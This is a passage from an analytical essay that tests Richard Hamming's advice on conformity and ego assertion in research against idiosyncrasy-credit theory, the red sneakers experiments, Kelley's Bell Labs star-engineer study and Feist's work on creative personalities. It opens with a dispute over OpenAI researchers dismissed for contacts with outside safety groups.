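Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The researchers' account is much more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in being believed, and OpenAI has not released evidence that would settle the matter. If OpenAI is right, the rules in question were more serious than the paperwork for a bicycle, and by breaking them the researchers lost the positions that let them influence the company. If the researchers are right, they were already working with the system, and this did not protect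 them when its expectations changed. Either way, Hamming's tip to act first and tell the boss afterward is bad advice for anyone who handles confidential material, because nobody can take information back after sharing it.

The choice between science and reform also doesn't fit this kind of work well. Korbak had studied why a new class of OpenAI models was harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to make the problem worse. Balesni's work was closer to reform, but Korbak's findings might have changed very little without something like it. Some reform also takes hardly any time. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and presumably none of them had to give up a research career to do it.

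The dispute soon reached Congress. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company.

### Hamming's possible reply

Hamming could accept much of this and keep his advice. He wanted scientists to think independently about their problems, and to save energy for that by conforming in small things. MIRI's groups have a president and a schedule, and Benson-Tilsen tells people to avoid unnecessary sacrifices, so neither example gives much support to someone who insists on wearing a bolo tie on Madison Avenue. Deciding which things are small is harder. A researcher may see the rules for talking to an auditor as procedure while the company sees them as a matter of trust, and the company can fire the researcher.

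In a profile reprinted by the IEEE Computer Society, Hamming said, "To reform the system, you have to be willing not to be liked." He could fairly ask reformers to know the consequences before starting. But he learned the effect of his western clothes by watching how long he waited for a machine, and he could then change them. An employee who learns the rules by being dismissed can't undo the dismissal, so employees need to know the rules beforehand. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help both employees who want to change the company and those who would rather leave that to others.

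## Evidence on conformity, independence and success

Hamming's advice to conform in small things assumes that fitting in saves more effort than it takes. He supported it with a few people he chose from memory, and two of them, the casually dressed Tukey and the man who asked for a bicycle, had great careers. He gave no example of a scientist whose clothes or manners ruined a promising start. The Irvine administrator's career stalled, but he was running an office rather than doing research, and his fault was refusing help. To find out whether ego assertion holds scientists back, Hamming would have needed to record how a group of young researchers dressed and behaved, then see decades later what each had produced.

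Hamming's memory may also have favored his successful predictions. He told the Bellcore audience that he had known at Los Alamos that Feynman would win a Nobel Prize, though not what for. But he also admitted that he had badly misjudged a colleague named Clogston, whom he would have fired. John Pierce, who ran the group, kept Clogston on, and Clogston then invented the cable that bears his name and went on to have a steady stream of good ideas. If Pierce had agreed with Hamming, Clogston might never have shown his ability, and Hamming would never have learned that he was wrong.

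### Earning the right to be odd

In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, the social psychologist Edwin Hollander (1958) tried to explain why leaders seem to follow their group's norms closely yet have more freedom than other members to break them. He proposed that leaders conform first and gain this freedom later. A new member who meets the group's expectations and is good at its work builds up favorable impressions, which Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit. This credit later allows the member to behave in ways that the group would punish in somebody else.

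Competence at the group's main activity, friendliness and a good reputation elsewhere all add to the balance. Odd behavior and poor performance reduce it. If it reaches zero, the others stop regarding the person as a member and may try to force them out. Hollander thought the same offense would reduce a respected member's balance less than a marginal member's. He gave the example of growing a beard, which could be disastrous for one fraternity member and hardly matter for another.

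People can earn more credit, unlike weirdness points in their simplest form. Credit also counts only with a particular group, which may explain Hamming's trouble on Madison Avenue. He had none with IBM's secretaries, however much he had with his colleagues. Tukey had plenty at Bell Labs but had to earn it again from each executive who had never heard of him. By 1986, most groups Hamming met already knew him by reputation.

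Hollander added, however, that a rise in status brings new expectations, and a leader whom the group expects to innovate can lose standing by being too cautious. By the same reasoning, a research group that values strange ideas may think less of a member who never has any. Members of such a group conform by being original in their research, regardless of how they dress.

Hollander's paper proposes a theory, with no experiment or survey to support it. He conceded that some of his assumptions, such as a single balance of credit that people know about and can draw on, were only approximations. The theory also risks circularity, since he defined credit by how much deviation the group allows. Saying that colleagues tolerate a rude genius because he has credit explains nothing unless somebody has measured his competence and earlier conformity separately from their tolerance.

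### The red sneakers experiments

Hollander thought odd behavior used up goodwill. Bellezza, Gino and Keinan (2013) tested in *The Red Sneakers Effect* whether it could also create goodwill. They reasoned that breaking a norm is risky, so an observer may conclude that anyone who does it on purpose must be important enough to get away with it.

In most of their experiments, people read a short description of somebody who either followed a norm or broke it, then rated that person's status or competence from 1 to 7. The questions differed between experiments, so the averages below can be compared only within a row.

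| Who gave the ratings | Whom they rated | Followed the norm | Broke the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants in Milan luxury shops | A shopper in a dress and fur coat, or in gym clothes | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Women at Milan's central station | The same shoppers | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| People at Harvard, mostly students | A professor at a top-tier university with a tie and no beard, or with a T-shirt and beard | 5.0 | 5.7 |
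| People at Harvard, mostly students | The same professors, at a university of unstated rank | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Online participants | A man in a black or a red bow tie at a black-tie party | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Online participants who read that he had not meant to break the dress code | The same men | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Online participants | An MIT student using the official slide design or his own in a business contest | 4.2 | 5.0 |

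The effect depends heavily on the observer. The shop assistants had an average of 12 years in the fashion business, and one said that "wealthy people sometimes dress very badly to demonstrate superiority." The women at the station had similar incomes but less experience of such shops, and drew the opposite conclusion. In the contest experiment, only people who scored high on a questionnaire about wanting to be unique rated the student higher for using his own slides. Low scorers rated him about the same either way.

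The setting and the apparent motive matter too. A T-shirt helped the professor only when the students knew that he taught at a top-tier university. The red bow tie stopped helping once participants read that its owner had not meant to break the dress code, although the statistical evidence that intention made the difference was borderline. Bellezza and colleagues tested only mild departures from the norm, and suggested that observers may accept only a certain range of behavior, outside which nonconformity might not raise anyone's status.

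These conditions make Hamming's experience at IBM less puzzling. The secretaries knew how visitors usually dressed, but he had come from Los Alamos and may have looked as if he didn't know any better. He also wanted a turn on the machine, whereas the experiments measured opinions, not how long anyone had to wait. A secretary could decide that the man in the bolo tie must be important and still give the free slot to somebody else.

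In a pilot study at a 2011 conference on consumer research, Bellezza and colleagues scored the clothes of 76 randomly chosen participants from 0 to 4 for formality and counted their publications. Participants who dressed less formally tended to have published more. The correlation between formality and publications was −0.35 for all peer-reviewed articles and −0.53 for articles in leading journals, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The relationship held after adjusting for gender and years since the doctorate.

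The relationship is fairly strong, but it is weaker evidence against Hamming than it first appears. The researchers recorded clothes and publications at a single time, so they could not tell whether casual dressers had always dressed that way or had relaxed after becoming successful. Hollander's theory predicts the second, and Hamming's account of his own life fits it. A graduate student who dresses like the most eminent person at a conference may be copying a privilege that came with eminence.

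The experiment that gave the effect its name is the weakest of them. A professor wore red Converse sneakers to teach a 90-minute class to business executives, and 59 men who had noticed the shoes rated her afterwards. Men who had owned shoes in a distinctive color gave her 5.6 on average, and the others gave her 5.1. She did not teach a comparison class in ordinary shoes, so the result cannot show that the sneakers raised anyone's opinion of her.

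The professor was Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers. Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, later reported to the dean of Harvard Business School on allegations of research misconduct against her. She has denied the allegations, which concerned other papers. Some of her colleagues then set up a website, Many Co-Authors. They asked her collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from and posted the answers without checking them. Both of her co-authors on the red sneakers paper replied, and the site lists her as having collected the data for none of the paper's six studies. This is reassuring, though the three researchers analyzed all the data together.

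Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the red sneakers effect. In *Super-Size Me*, Tunca, Ziano and Xu repeated a related experiment, in which choosing a larger product made a person seem higher in status. The original experiment found a very large difference between large and small products, about 1.5 standard deviations. The replication, with 415 participants, found a difference of 0.09, which is close to nothing. The red sneakers effect may be more reliable, but a researcher would be unwise to rely on it when choosing what to wear to an interview.

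### The Bell Labs engineers

Hamming never interviewed the abler colleagues who produced less than he did. Robert Kelley, a business school professor, came closer to doing so, also at Bell Labs. *How to be a star engineer* (Kelley, 1999) begins with almost the same puzzle as Hamming's talk: Bell Labs hired the best graduates of the most prestigious universities, but only a few lived up to their apparent brilliance, and most became solid performers of average productivity.

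Kelley and Janet Caplan published their study of the laboratory's engineers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1993. According to Thekkingarmidlun's *How to become a star at work*, a summary of Kelley's later book, nine work habits separated the stars from the average performers, and two years of testing found that cleverness, confidence, ambition and having the right boss did not. People at the company had expected those four to matter. Indisputably's *High-Performance in the Workplace*, a blog post about the study, begins its list of the habits with taking initiative, networking and self-management.

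Networking here meant drawing on coworkers' expertise and sharing one's own with people who needed it. Kelley and Caplan described an average engineer who got stuck, called various experts and waited for replies. Stars seldom had to wait, because they had built up their contacts before they needed them. Hamming likewise built goodwill with the secretaries at Murray Hill by joking with them before he needed their help.

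The finding about intelligence is weaker than it sounds. Bell Labs had already selected people for academic ability, so its engineers differed in ability much less than people in general do. A trait that everyone in a group shares cannot explain why some members do better, even if nobody could have joined without it. The study therefore suggests what matters among very able people, but leaves open how much good habits would help someone less able. Kelley's *Stars Are Made, Not Born* does offer an encouraging example, though, like Tukey, he is just one memorable man. Peter, a Bell Labs troubleshooter without a college education, solved problems that stumped his scientist coworkers.

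Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Experts may answer a star's call quickly because the caller is already a star. If managers' opinions help decide who counts as a star, a well-known engineer has an advantage over an equally productive one who keeps quiet. Productivity also differs from Hamming's goal, which was work on the level of a Nobel Prize. An engineer can be extremely productive without doing work of that kind.

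With these limits, the study supports Hamming on total control better than on ego assertion. The Irvine administrator had cut himself off from help, which is the opposite of networking. But wearing a bolo tie would not stop an engineer from sharing knowledge generously. According to Indisputably, taking initiative included going beyond one's stated job and promoting new ideas, which some bosses would regard as making trouble.

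### Difficult people and creative science

Hamming told his audience to be pleasant to secretaries, but in the discussion afterwards he was less sure that pleasantness and great science went together. Asked about stress, he said he had incipient ulcers for most of his years at Bell Labs. "You can be a nice guy or you can be a great scientist," he said, and he cited the baseball manager Leo Durocher's remark that nice guys finish last. If he was right, some of the defects he warned against may be linked to scientific talent.

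A 1998 meta-analysis by the psychologist Gregory Feist combined the results of many earlier studies to compare scientists with nonscientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with nonartists. He concluded that creative people are in general more open to new experience and less conventional. They also tend to be more self-confident, ambitious, dominant, hostile and impulsive.

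Feist's conclusion gives some support to Hamming's concession that a person cannot be original in only one area. It also suggests that appearing to conform is harder than Hamming implied, since it takes constant effort for an impulsive person who doubts conventions. But Feist's findings are average differences between groups, so plenty of creative scientists are agreeable. The findings also do not show that each trait helps. Doubting what everyone believes is obviously useful in research, but hostility might help someone ignore discouragement, or it might just be common among ambitious people.

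Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose a laboratory keeps pleasant researchers if they are competent, but keeps difficult ones only if they are brilliant. The difficult researchers still working there will be more creative than the pleasant ones, even if being difficult has never helped any of them. The Young Turks at Bell Labs may be an example. Success might also make people harder to deal with, since colleagues forgive an eminent scientist for behavior that would get a beginner into trouble.

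Someone who wants to be more creative therefore has little reason to become more hostile. The evidence is more useful to managers, who risk missing some original people if they hire only those who are easy to get along with. That risk is larger in a young field that needs explorers.

### What a small steady price could cost

Hamming said that the trouble caused by ego assertion adds up over a lifetime, but he never estimated how much. His remark about compound interest suggests a way to estimate it. Bode had explained Tukey's knowledge by telling Hamming he would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for as many years. Hamming concluded that if two people are equally able and one works 10% more, that person will produce more than twice as much as the other. He declined to give a rate of growth but said it was very high.

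The following calculation is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that knowledge grows in proportion to effort and to the knowledge a person already has, and that output at any moment is effort multiplied by knowledge. Let G be the factor by which knowledge grows over a career at full effort, and let e be the share of full effort that a researcher actually puts in. Knowledge then grows by a factor of G^e, and lifetime output, compared with a career at full effort, is

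(G^e − 1) / (G − 1).

If G is 10, a researcher who loses 5% of their effort to needless friction, or about two hours in a forty-hour week, produces about 12% less over a career. Without compounding, the loss would be 5%. Compounding therefore more than doubles the loss, but losing 12% would not ruin a career. In this model, it doesn't matter whether the friction comes early or late, because hours lost early slow all later learning, hours lost late would have been the most productive, and the two effects cancel out.

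Hamming's own figure, a doubling of output from 10% more work, requires much faster growth. With G at 10, working 10% more raises output by about 29%. Doubling output requires a G of about 1,000, which over forty years means that knowledge doubles every four years and that a researcher is a thousand times as productive at the end as at the beginning. At that rate, losing 5% of one's effort would reduce lifetime output by about 29%.

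Other parts of the talk make such growth hard to believe. Hamming said that most mathematicians and theoretical physicists do their best work when young, which he blamed partly on the committees and fame that follow early success. He also wanted researchers to change fields about every seven years and start over "as a baby," because they use up their ideas. A researcher who changes fields gives up some of the knowledge that was supposed to compound.

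In the formula, effort spent on fitting in also counts the same as any other lost effort. Changing a jacket takes a minute, so conforming was probably worthwhile for Hamming. A researcher who has to spend two hours a week rehearsing small talk and worrying about seeming strange would lose the same 12% by conforming as another loses through friction.
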